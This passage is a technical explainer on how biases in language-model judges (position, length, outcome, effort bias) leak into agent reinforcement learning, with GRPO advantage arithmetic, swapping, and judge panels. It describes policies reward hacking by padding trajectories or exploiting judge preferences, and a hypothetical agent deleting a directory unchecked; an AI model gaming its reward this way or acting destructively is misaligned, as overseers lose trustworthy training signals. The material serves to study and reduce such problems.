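# Debiasing language-model reward judges for agent training

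## How a judge's biases enter an agent's training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score called a reward, and has its weights updated to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In chess, the rules determine the reward. But no such rules exist for much of what people want from an AI agent, a language model that clicks, types, runs code and calls other software over many steps. Whether an agent answered an angry customer well or worked carefully is a matter of judgement, which developers can hand to another language model, called the judge. When the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, its biases affect what the agent learns. If the judge favours long answers, the agent earns more reward for length and learns to write longer answers.

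Debiasing methods try to remove a judge's biases or keep them out of the reward. How much a bias matters depends on the training loop.

### From attempt to reward

The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the full record of a multi-step rollout, including its actions, tool outputs, messages and final result. For example, a web agent might be asked to change the delivery address on an open order. At each step it receives a screenshot or a text outline of the page and responds with an action, such as clicking at a coordinate or typing a string. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, puts typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps, usually with a reward of one for success at the end and zero for every earlier step.

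The judge evaluates an attempt after it ends. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), for example, compared judges on web-agent trajectories. The judges read the goal, the sequence of steps (page address, action, and the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters) and a text outline of the final page. The language models among them returned a probability of success, plus verdicts on side effects and on needless looping. In training, a number like that probability becomes the reward. The policy produces several rollouts of the same task, the judge scores them, an algorithm uses the scores to update the policy's weights, and the updated policy produces the next batch.

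A judge can score one output alone (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). *To Jev* used pointwise judging. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) used pairwise judging to train a tool-using agent, and its judge compared two whole trajectories, including the agent's private reasoning. Some judges decide whether the task succeeded, while process judges rate the individual steps or the quality of the work.

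Researchers first used language models as judges to evaluate chatbots. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) traces pairwise judging to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) already described such judges as a source of training rewards. Work on judges for agents is more recent. *SeekJudge* (2026) presents a judge that is built specifically to reward computer-use agents and makes its own tool calls while it examines a trajectory.

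A program can often check an agent's result directly because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a web page offers hard evidence, such as a changed address or a confirmed database entry. But *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared automatic evaluators of web agents with expert labels, found that rule-based checks underestimated success, since fixed rules can reject a good trajectory over an inconsequential difference. The language-model judges instead accepted too many failed trajectories. None exceeded 70% precision, which is the share of trajectories marked successful that the experts also called successful. Newer judges seem more careful. On 292 trajectories from the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports precision of 77–89% for its language-model judges, but they recognised only 35–65% of the real successes. The two tests used different samples and set-ups, so comparing them gives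 only a rough idea of progress.

Random errors in a judge would slow learning, because they would push the policy in no particular direction. Bias produces errors that depend on a recognisable feature of the task or the output, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. According to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), bias in a judge that supplies rewards is a concern because the policy may learn to exploit it without getting any better. Raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

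### The preferences in question

Ye and colleagues catalogued twelve judge biases and illustrated most of them with the question of whether 3.11 is greater than 3.8, where the wrong answer is that it is. A judge with position bias picks an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Verbosity bias leads a judge to favor the wrong answer when it is padded with "As we all know, in mathematics", authority bias when it cites an invented textbook reference with a page number, and bandwagon bias when the instructions include the claim that 90% of people believe it is better. The catalogue also covers emotional tone, a judge's preference for its own output, and the effect of telling a judge that an answer is a refined version of an earlier one.

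Polish can also bias a judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that fake references and rich formatting sway both language-model and human judges. All of this evidence concerns single answers. A confident closing summary or a log line claiming that every check passed might similarly sway a judge evaluating an agent, but this evidence does not measure those effects.

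A judge that picks a longer answer because it tells the reader more may be judging correctly, but a judge that gives padding the same credit is biased. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, splits a judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which does depend on length.

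Outcome bias is the habit of rating the same decision higher because its result happened to be good. It matters particularly for agents because a trajectory usually ends with a visible result. The classic evidence comes from people. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the quality of thinking behind a series of medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with bypass surgery on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The same students rated both versions at separate points in the questionnaire, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which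 probably made the gap smaller.

The stated odds are the important part of the design because outcomes can be good evidence about a decision when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew. A crash, for example, is some reason to suspect bad planning. Baron and Hershey gave their subjects all the information the physician had, which ruled out this reason for judging by the outcome. In a later experiment they ruled it out more thoroughly by using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Subjects still rated a choice about 10 points higher when it won than when it lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. They even gave a safe choice more credit when the rejected gamble would have lost.

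People can show outcome bias even when they believe outcomes should not count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the original 20 participants whether outcomes should affect the rating, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. Eight people is a tiny sample, but the main effect held up when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants and a pre-registered plan. Something similar happens when people evaluate machines. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 participants do a picture-recognition task with an automated adviser. Participants lost more trust in the adviser after a wrong recommendation when their own final answer was also wrong.

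A process judge could show the same bias as the students. Suppose one coding agent deletes a directory without looking inside, and the directory turns out to be empty. Another does the same and destroys the only copy of a dataset. If the judge rates the first agent's step higher, the policy learns that checking is optional when the outcome happens to be good. Baron and Hershey's caveat applies here too. A passing test suite can show that an edit was correct when the judge could not have worked that out from the code, and a higher score is then reasonable. The score is biased if the outcome changes it even though the judge already has all the information the agent had when it acted.

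### How far the human comparison goes

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. They think the models probably acquired these biases from human-written training data and human feedback. That is plausible, but the tests show only that the models' biases resemble human ones, not where they came from. A model may make the same mistake as a person for a different reason, and a remedy aimed at the human reason may then have no effect on the model.

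Some details fit poorly with the idea that judges inherit their biases from people. The direction of position bias varies from judge to judge, and *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second slot in one model and almost none in another. Most judges also seem to favor length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on pairs of single answers in seven languages. Ten of the twelve chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did on the same pairs. The averages were 64.9% for judges and 60.2% for people, so people like length too, at least when it comes with content. The judges' excess preference matters when they supply the reward, because a policy that satisfies such a judge perfectly will write longer answers than its users want.

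### Three ways to measure a bias

The simplest measure is consistency under swapping, which is how often a judge picks the same candidate when it sees a pair again in the opposite order. The test is easy to run because it needs no correct labels, but it can't detect a judge that is consistently wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives an example from repeated judging of the same inputs. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of agents that must follow a service policy while changing records, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time and with the benchmark's own scoring 56.2% of the time.

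The second measure is a signed preference between equally good outputs. If two such outputs differ only in length, or only in their place in the prompt, an unbiased judge should favor neither on average. For position, Mikhailov and colleagues score a choice of the first slot as +1, the second as −1 and a tie as 0, then average over both orders. The better answer in each pair therefore appears equally often in each slot, so the effect of its quality cancels out.

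A judge can have a signed score near zero and still change its verdict often when the answers are swapped, because opposite errors cancel in the average. Two of the judges in that comparison, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, had position scores of −0.01 and 0.00, but Claude Sonnet 4 kept its verdict after the swap 87.4% of the time and Qwen3-32B only 68.1%. Qwen3-32B chose the first slot in both orders on 4.9% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders on 5.7%, so these errors nearly cancelled. Most of its remaining inconsistencies must be cases where it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Developers can use the signed score to see the direction of a judge's bias, and consistency to see how often an irrelevant change alters its verdict.

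The third measure is accuracy after someone inserts a misleading cue. Ye and colleagues record the judge's verdict on a prompt, have another model alter the prompt without changing the correctness of the answers (by adding a fake citation or padding, for example), and record the verdict again. They count any change in the verdict against the judge. When the correct answers are known, one can also measure how often the cue turns a right verdict into a wrong one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* counts only pairs that the judge first got right, which separates bias from incompetence. If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and a fake citation flips 20 of those 80, the cue's success rate is 25%.

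KC's BabelJudge combines all three ideas and avoids the need for human labels. It takes a good reference answer and damages a copy by dropping sentences, shuffling them, corrupting the numbers, removing names, or padding the text with repeated sentences, so the original is better by construction. The padded copies are the most informative, because there the worse answer is also the longer one. A small open model (a compressed Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters) preferred the padded copy 7.5% of the time on English text and 25% on Hindi text. Its position bias in English was slight, with a 7-point difference in win rate between the two orders, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 63% of items. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten reference answers per language.

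BabelJudge also merges its measurements into a single reliability score:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))

Here v is the share of padded answers that the judge prefers. For English, the formula gives 0.700, although the raw accuracy is 0.815. The last factor has no effect until v exceeds one half, so it does not lower the Hindi score, even though the judge prefers the padded answer in a quarter of cases. That may be acceptable for ranking judges, but it is too lenient for a reward, since a policy can find the cases where padding works.

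Judges' biases have been measured less on agent trajectories than on text. BabelJudge defines nine ways to damage a trajectory, including wrong arguments, calls to tools that do not exist, and redundant repeated steps. It defines trajectory-length bias as the rate at which a judge prefers the version with redundant steps, but reports no value for it, and the text results cannot settle whether judges prefer long trajectories. The closest finding is from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges and other reward models that rate whole trajectories. When the available tools were irrelevant to the request, judges often marked down an efficient direct answer and rewarded an agent that made unnecessary calls. The paper calls this effort bias and warns that agents could pad their trajectories to exploit it. That warning is a prediction, because the benchmark is a fixed set of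 outputs with known labels and no policy had adapted to it. Position bias has been observed in a real training run, where the pairwise judge in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* favoured whichever trajectory came first in about 60% of comparisons.

### What the policy actually feels

A judge's score does not reach the policy raw. Among the algorithms that train agents through live interaction, Hu and colleagues name GRPO, group relative policy optimization, as the dominant family. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the advantage:

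advantage of rollout i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the actions in a trajectory more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the basic form, every step gets the same advantage as the whole trajectory, so if a padded trajectory gets a positive advantage, training reinforces the padding along with the useful steps.

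If the judge adds the same constant b to every reward in the group, the mean also rises by b, and subtracting the mean removes the constant. If the judge multiplies every reward by a positive factor a, the numerator and the standard deviation are both multiplied by a, and the division cancels the factor. A judge that is uniformly too generous, or that uniformly compresses its scores, therefore gives the policy the same signal as a judge that does neither.

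Take three rollouts that deserve 4, 5 and 6, and suppose the weakest is also the longest.

| Rewards in the group | Weakest and longest | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 (deserved) | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 6, 7, 8 (2 added to all) | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 8, 10, 12 (all doubled) | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 6, 5, 6 (2 added to the longest only) | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 |

A bias harms this kind of training when it differs between the rollouts being compared. The length bonus in the last row is no bigger than the bonus every rollout received in the second row, but with it the update encourages the worst rollout as strongly as the best. It also discourages the middle rollout, whose reward did not change.

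Even a small bias can strongly affect the update. If three rollouts are equally good and each deserves a 5, but the judge adds 0.1 to the longest, the rewards are 5, 5 and 5.1, and the advantages are about −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push towards length as strong as it would be if the gap in rewards were much larger. As a policy improves and its rollouts become more alike in quality, groups like this should become more common, so a preference that looked negligible on a benchmark can determine the update. Removing the length bonus does not solve the problem if another feature then breaks the tie, which is known as bias substitution.

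Outcome bias works the same way. A process judge might rate four rollouts for care. The two careful ones should score 6 and the two careless ones 4, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, but the judge adds 2 points whenever the task succeeded. This bonus makes no difference if all four succeeded or all four failed, but it can distort the advantages when results are mixed. If only one of the careless rollouts succeeded, the rewards become 6, 6, 6 and 4, and that rollout's advantage rises from −1 to about +0.58.

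This invariance is a property of the algorithm, though, and holds only while the judge's score is the whole reward. If developers add the score to a second reward, such as a point for passing the tests, rescaling the judge's scores changes how much the tests count. The invariance also fails when a fixed threshold turns scores into pass or fail. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and three rollouts deserve scores of 4, 5 and 6, so that only the best should pass. If the judge gives each rollout two extra points, all three pass, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. Developers face the same problem when they use a judge as a filter, keeping the trajectories it marks as successful and fine-tuning the agent on them. Every failure that passes the filter becomes an example for the agent to copy, and *AgentRewardBench* calls low precision a severe limit for this use.

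## Swapping and randomising the order of candidates

The obvious remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of candidates twice, once with A first and once with B first. Developers match each verdict to the right candidate, so a win for the first slot counts for A in one call and for B in the other. They then average the two results, or record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

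A small model shows how well this works. Write the judge's preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins, so that zero means an even chance. Suppose the judge perceives a quality difference d in A's favour and adds a bonus b for whichever candidate is in the first slot:

log-odds that A wins when A is first = d + b

log-odds that A wins when A is second = d − b

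If d = 0.3 and b = 0.5, an unbiased judge would choose A with probability 0.574. This judge chooses A with probability of about 0.69 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.57, so swapping removes almost all of the distortion. A bonus of this size is realistic, since it gives the first slot 62% of the wins between equally good candidates, close to the rate for the judge in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*.

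Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover d exactly, because (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. A single order cannot recover d, because log-odds of 0.8 could come from a large quality difference and no bias, or from a small difference and a large bonus. *BayesJudge* proves this for a model of the same form. In its tests on simulated judges with a known bias, the estimate from a single order stayed clearly wrong, while the estimate from swapped pairs settled near the true value.

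### When the judge returns only a verdict

Many judges return only a letter, not a probability. If the judge in the example always gives its more likely answer, it picks A when A is first and B when B is first. Developers record the conflicting verdicts as a tie, which hides the real difference of 0.3. Averaging doesn't help, because one win and one loss average to a half, the same score as a tie. In this model, the two verdicts disagree whenever the quality difference is smaller than the slot bonus.

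Less information is lost if the judge samples its verdicts in proportion to its probabilities. A wins both calls 31% of the time, B wins both 17% of the time, and the two calls disagree the other 52% of the time. If a disagreement counts as half a win, A's expected reward is again 0.57, though any single reward is noisy.

Developers can also discard the splits. Under the model, this cancels the slot bonus exactly, because the log-odds that A rather than B wins both calls are (d + b) + (d − b) = 2d. But it removes more than half of the comparisons in this example, and these tend to be the ones where the candidates are close.

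Recording a tie when the judge's two verdicts disagree also hides the reason for the disagreement. The candidates may be equally good, or the judge's bias towards one position may have outweighed a real difference in quality. *BayesJudge* lets its judges answer "tie" directly, and proves that forced choices between A and B cannot reveal how often two candidates are equally good.

### How unevenly judges show the bias

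*BayesJudge* estimated the slot preference of three judges on pairs of summaries, so its results concern single answers. Its bias parameter β is half the bonus b used here, and a negative value means that the judge favours the second slot. The estimates of β were about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. The table uses these estimates for a pair with the same quality difference as before, d = 0.3, for which an unbiased judge would choose A with probability 0.574. The probabilities exclude ties.

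| Judge | Slot bonus b | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.574 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.555 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −4.70 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.503 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have no slot preference, since the uncertainty range for its estimate includes zero. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, swapping removes the bias but leaves almost no information about which summary is better. Among the 908 pairs on which its two verdicts conflicted, it chose the second slot both times on 794 and the first slot both times on one. A developer who saw only the averaged rewards might conclude that the summaries were equally good.

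Candidate order can also largely determine a judge's accuracy. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on single answers with a benchmark's pairs in their original order, with every pair flipped, and with a random mixture of the two. On PPE-IFEval, which tests how well judges identify the response that follows its instructions, the 7-billion-parameter judge RRM-7B scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. It scored 51.0% on the mixture, about the same as guessing.

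If the better answer was always in the same slot, those two accuracies correspond to an average quality signal of about 0.14 and a slot bonus of about 1.0 in log-odds. This crude calculation treats every pair as equally hard, but it suggests that the slot counted for about seven times as much as quality. The same judge's accuracy changed by only 8.2 points on the chat portion of another benchmark, RewardBench, so a single bias figure for a judge can be misleading.

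Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy changed by 22.1 points for RRM-7B, by 4.6 and 6.2 points for two versions of RM-R1-7B, and by 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM, built by Xu and colleagues, writes a list of criteria for the task and then compares the answers against it. However, a small change is weaker evidence about bias than a large one, because flipping every pair leaves accuracy roughly unchanged even for a heavily biased judge if the benchmark already puts the better answer first in half of its pairs.

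Rubric-ARM's developers shuffled the order of the answers during training and credit the shuffling with much of the judge's stability, but they report no version trained without it. An earlier judge, Rubric-RM, also writes criteria first but learned by imitation alone, and it moved by only 2.5 points, so writing the criteria before comparing the answers may account for part of the stability.

### Order and cost in a training group

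Pairwise judging can supply rewards for GRPO by giving each rollout the share of its comparisons that it wins, but this takes a lot of compute. Comparing each of eight rollouts with every other makes 28 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls. Each call contains two rollouts, so the judge processes 112 rollouts' worth of text, compared with eight for a pointwise judge. Developers may accept this fourteenfold increase for short answers, but it is harder to justify for long agent trajectories.

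Choosing a random order for each pair brings the number of calls back to 28. Every rollout then has the same chance of getting the favoured slot, so the bias cancels on average over many groups. Within one group, some rollouts will still get that slot more often than others.

Suppose all eight rollouts are equally good, the slot bonus is 0.5 and the judge samples its verdicts. A rollout's share of wins then has a standard deviation of 0.19 if each pair is judged once in a random order, and 0.13 if each pair is judged in both orders. Most of that reduction comes from the second call, since two calls in independently random orders would also give about 0.13. Swapping matters much more when the judge always gives its likelier verdict. A single random order then still gives 0.19, all of it from slot assignments, and GRPO would turn those chance differences into full-sized advantages. Judging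 both orders makes every comparison a tie.

The order also has to be truly random. If software listed rollouts in the order they finished, shorter ones would tend to come first, and a judge that favours the first slot would reward brevity. The policy cannot control its slot directly, but it could learn any feature that predicts the slot.

A design that needs fewer judge calls compares every rollout with the same fixed opponent, which takes eight calls for eight rollouts, or 16 with swapping. If the rollout always comes first, every rollout gets the same bonus, and GRPO removes most of it by subtracting the group mean. Suppose three rollouts differ in quality from the opponent by −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in log-odds, and the reward is the judge's probability of preferring the rollout. An unbiased judge gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding a first-slot bonus of 0.5 in log-odds raises every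 reward but only changes the advantages to −1.25, 0.05 and 1.20. A small bias remains because equal shifts in log-odds produce slightly unequal shifts in probability.

Even with a fixed opponent, a position bias strong enough to decide every verdict leaves no training signal in the group, because the rollouts all win or all lose. Swapping the order doesn't help, since each rollout then gets one win and one loss. Only a less biased judge, or one that reports usable probabilities, can recover the differences between rollouts.

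To compute the reward for policy training, Rubric-ARM uses a judge to compare each of the policy's sampled answers with a single reference answer to the same prompt. The policy writes the reference by always choosing its most likely next token. The judge makes each comparison in both orders under the same criteria. The reward is 1 if the sampled answer wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. Rubric-ARM also has a separate method that trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using only pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

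An appendix also says that the order is randomised when reward signals are collected and that this reduces position bias in policy training. This description differs from the two-order formula and may refer to the judge's own training.

No experiment isolated the effect of swapping on the policy. The policy model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 46.8 on a set of instruction-following and preference benchmarks before training, 55.4 after GRPO with Rubric-ARM as the judge, and 52.3 after GRPO with RM-R1. The two judges differ in much more than how they order candidates, and no run used Rubric-ARM with one fixed order. Swapping probably contributed little, because the judge was already stable and comparing every answer with the same opponent would have cancelled most of any constant advantage from position. All of these results concern single answers.

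### Training a judge to ignore order

Swapping doubles the computation each comparison needs for as long as the judge is in use. Developers can instead train the judge to be less sensitive to order. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with GRPO and 22,000 synthetic pairs of single answers. For everyday prompts, a model produced the worse answer by distorting the instruction and answering the distorted version. For mathematics, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. Every pair therefore had a known correct verdict.

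Whitehouse and colleagues compared several ways of handling order. One judge saw each pair in a single random order, and another saw both orders and earned a reward for each correct verdict. A third earned a reward only if it was right in both orders. They also trained a pointwise judge, which scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if the better answer got the higher score. These are the results for the versions with 8 billion parameters on PPE Correctness, a benchmark with known right answers:

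| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, reward only if right in both | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Training the judge on both orders made almost no difference on this benchmark, although on the smaller JudgeBench it raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 36.6% to 42.0%. Rewarding consistency did more. Compared with training on both orders, it reduced flips by 8.1 points and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 4.8 points. The share judged wrongly in both orders must therefore have risen by 3.3 points, so part of the drop in flips was not an improvement in accuracy.

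The pointwise judge's lead also shrinks when a flip or a tie counts as half right, which is closer to how rewards work. The consistency-trained pairwise judge then scores 58.3% and the pointwise judge 58.5%. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge leads by about three points under the same scoring. The pointwise judge is attractive for training mainly because it scores each response alone, so it can't favour a position, and because it needs only eight calls for eight rollouts.

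Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, changed the training algorithm itself. They had noticed that judges contradict themselves more often on difficult reasoning questions, which they interpret as guessing. Ordinary GRPO treats a pair and its swapped version as two unrelated tasks. Their method, equivalent-initial-state GRPO, treats them as two forms of one task. The judge produces 16 verdicts in each order, and the algorithm compares each verdict with all 32 and also with the 16 from its own order:

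advantage = (reward − mean of all 32) / standard deviation of all 32 + (reward − mean of its own order) / standard deviation of its own order

Suppose the judge is right in 14 of 16 attempts when the better answer comes first and in 4 of 16 when it comes second. Ignoring a small reward for correct formatting, a correct verdict has an advantage of 1.26 in the easier order and 2.61 in the harder order. Training therefore most strongly reinforces correct verdicts that go against the judge's preference for the first answer.

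The starting judge, CompassJudger-7B, judged 49.1% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders and kept its verdict after a swap on 68.9%. Ordinary GRPO training, with the better answer first in half the pairs, raised these figures to 52.0% and 73.4%. Training on every pair in both orders took twice as long and gave 51.7% and 77.7%. The new algorithm reached 56.9% and 81.1% without the extra training time. When the developers used only the comparison across all 32 verdicts, the judge barely improved.

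As in J1, the judge became more consistent partly by making the same mistake in both orders. The share of JudgeBench pairs that it got wrong in both orders rose from 19.7% to 24.3%. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a larger set that the same team built, the share rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. Counting a flip as half right, accuracy improved by only about 1.5 points on each benchmark. Random ordering averages out errors that depend on an answer's position, but errors that remain when the answers are swapped depend on the answers themselves, and a policy trained on this reward may learn to produce whatever causes them.

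J4R's results also call for caution because they depend on settings. Accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench rose from 40.7% with 24 verdicts per pair to 45.0% with 32, a surprisingly large jump for a modest change. Training on reasoning questions also lowered the judge's accuracy on a test of helpfulness and safety from 83.3% to 77.8%. J1 and J4R tested their judges on fixed sets of single answers, so these results measure how well the judges resist reordering but not what a policy trained with these judges would learn.

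### When the score options have an order

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, so there are no candidates to swap. But its rubric can still contain a list, such as scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order, and the judge could favour a score because of its position in that list. Balanced permutation applies the idea of swapping to these options. Developers run the judge with the rubric in several orders, chosen so that every score appears equally often in each position, and average the results. Five rotations of the list are enough for five options, whereas trying every order would take 120 calls.

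For example, without any bias from the order of the options, a judge might choose scores of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average of 2.10. If it gave double weight to whichever option came first, its average would be 1.92 when the list started with 1, 2.07 when it started with 2 and 2.31 when it started with 3. The mean over these three rotations of the list is again 2.10, to two decimals.

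As with a fixed opponent, a constant list order may do limited harm under GRPO, because every rollout in the group is scored with the same list. However, the distortion is larger when the judge has low confidence in the score. A bonus for option 1 could lower such a score a good deal, but would have little effect on a rollout that the judge scores 3 with high confidence. Balanced permutation reduces that difference, though it requires several calls per rollout. The definition of each score has to move with its number, or the permutation will change the rubric.

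J4R's algorithm could also train this kind of invariance into a judge. The paper illustrates the method with a multiple-choice question whose options are reordered, so the letter of the correct answer changes but its content does not.

### What swapping leaves in place

Swapping the order of two candidates cancels a judge's preference only if the swap changes which candidate the preference favours. Suppose A is slightly worse than B (d = −0.3) but longer, and the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer and 0.1 to those of the answer shown first. The log-odds for A are then 0.3 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. If the judge always gives its more likely verdict, it picks A, the worse answer, in both orders and so appears consistent. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the effect of position but leaves the 0.5 for length. It also leaves any preference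 for confident wording, rich formatting or other features that stay with the answer when the order changes.

Keeping only the pairs on which the verdicts from both orders agree can strengthen a judge's bias towards longer answers. For example, a judge that samples its verdicts might prefer a longer but worse answer about 55% of the time, even with no bonus for position. Among the pairs kept, it would prefer that answer about 60% of the time, because requiring two matching verdicts doubles the length bonus along with the quality difference. Swapping can also reduce accuracy, as it did for some judges on adversarial pairs in a comparison of nine debiasing strategies.

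Developers can swap the order of two complete agent trajectories, but they cannot reorder the steps within one. Each action depends on what the agent had already seen, so moving a tool's output ahead of the call that produced it would falsify the record. A judge might give too much weight to the final message of a long trajectory or too little attention to the middle. Swapping the trajectories leaves the steps within each in the same order, so the judge can make the same mistake both times.

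## Combining several judges

Developers can combine scores from several judges to try to reduce a bias toward long or confident-sounding answers, which swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct. Combining scores works better when the judges make different mistakes.

The simplest panel is one judge sampled several times. Averaging the samples reduces the randomness in the judge's answers but not its consistent errors. A judge that is consistent but often wrong, like the one in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, would gain almost nothing from more samples. Developers can also vary the prompt, such as by rewording the rubric, or use models from different companies in the hope that different training produces different errors.

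### Rules for combining the scores

The most common rule is to take the mean. A majority vote turns each score into a pass or a fail and takes the more frequent verdict. The minimum takes the lowest score, so a single sceptical judge can hold the reward down. A fourth rule subtracts a penalty when the judges disagree:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

Developers choose λ, the weight of the penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum and this penalised mean. Here is how the four rules treat five judges' scores, with λ = 0.5 and a pass mark of 5 for the majority vote:

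| Scores from five judges | Mean | Majority | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average work, judges correct: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | pass | 5 | 5 |
| Poor work, one judge fooled: 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5 | fail | 4 | 3 |
| Good work, one judge too harsh: 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | pass | 1 | 3 |
| Poor work, all judges fooled: 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | pass | 9 | 9 |

The mean gives poor work that fools one judge the same reward as average work. The minimum and the penalised mean prevent this, but they also rank good work below average work when one judge is too harsh, so the policy may learn to avoid whatever that judge scores low. The majority vote ranks the work correctly in both cases but hides differences in degree. None of these rules helps when the work fools all five judges.

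Taking the minimum also requires the judges to use the same scale. If one judge scores everything two points lower than the others, its score will almost always be the minimum, and the other judges will rarely affect the result. If the scores are averaged instead, GRPO cancels that constant difference, although a judge whose scores vary more still has more influence.

The scale problem is worse for reward models, which learn to score answers from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that this training determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Each reward model can therefore add its own arbitrary constant to the scores for each prompt, which makes a minimum or median across models meaningless. They fixed this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum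 of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

For yes-or-no verdicts, taking the minimum means accepting only what every judge approves. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) used this rule for generated database queries. Unanimity suits a filter for training data, where accepting a failure is harmful, but it also rejects more good work. If three judges each recognised half of the successful trajectories, the middle of the range in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, and their misses were independent, a unanimous panel would keep only one success in eight.

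### What an average of correlated judges is worth

Write each judge's score as the true quality plus an error. Suppose the errors of n judges all have variance s, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average error = [n × s + n(n − 1) × r × s] / n² = s × (r + (1 − r) / n)

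Adding judges shrinks only the second term. For five judges with r = 0.6, the variance is s × (0.6 + 0.08), or 0.68s. An average of m independent judges would have variance s / m, so this panel is equivalent to 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5, independent judges. Two such judges are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

This formula describes how much the errors scatter, so it does not cover a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds half a point to the longer rollout, the average does too, however many judges there are.

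A panel can strengthen the effect of a shared bias, because averaging reduces the noise that partly hid it. Suppose two rollouts are equally good, and each judge adds 0.1 to the longer one, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each rollout. A single judge scores the longer rollout higher 56% of the time, the mean of five judges 62% of the time, and the mean of 25 judges 76% of the time. In a GRPO group of two, the higher-scored rollout gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, so the longer rollout's average advantage is 0.11 with one judge, 0.25 with five and 0.52 with 25. Averaging also makes real differences in quality easier to learn, for the same reason, so this is not a reason to avoid panels.

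Averaging the judges' scores dilutes a bias that only one judge has. If one judge in five adds a point to answers from its own model family, the panel's mean rises by only 0.2 points. This could matter in training, where the policy may come from the same family as one of its judges.

### How independent real judges are

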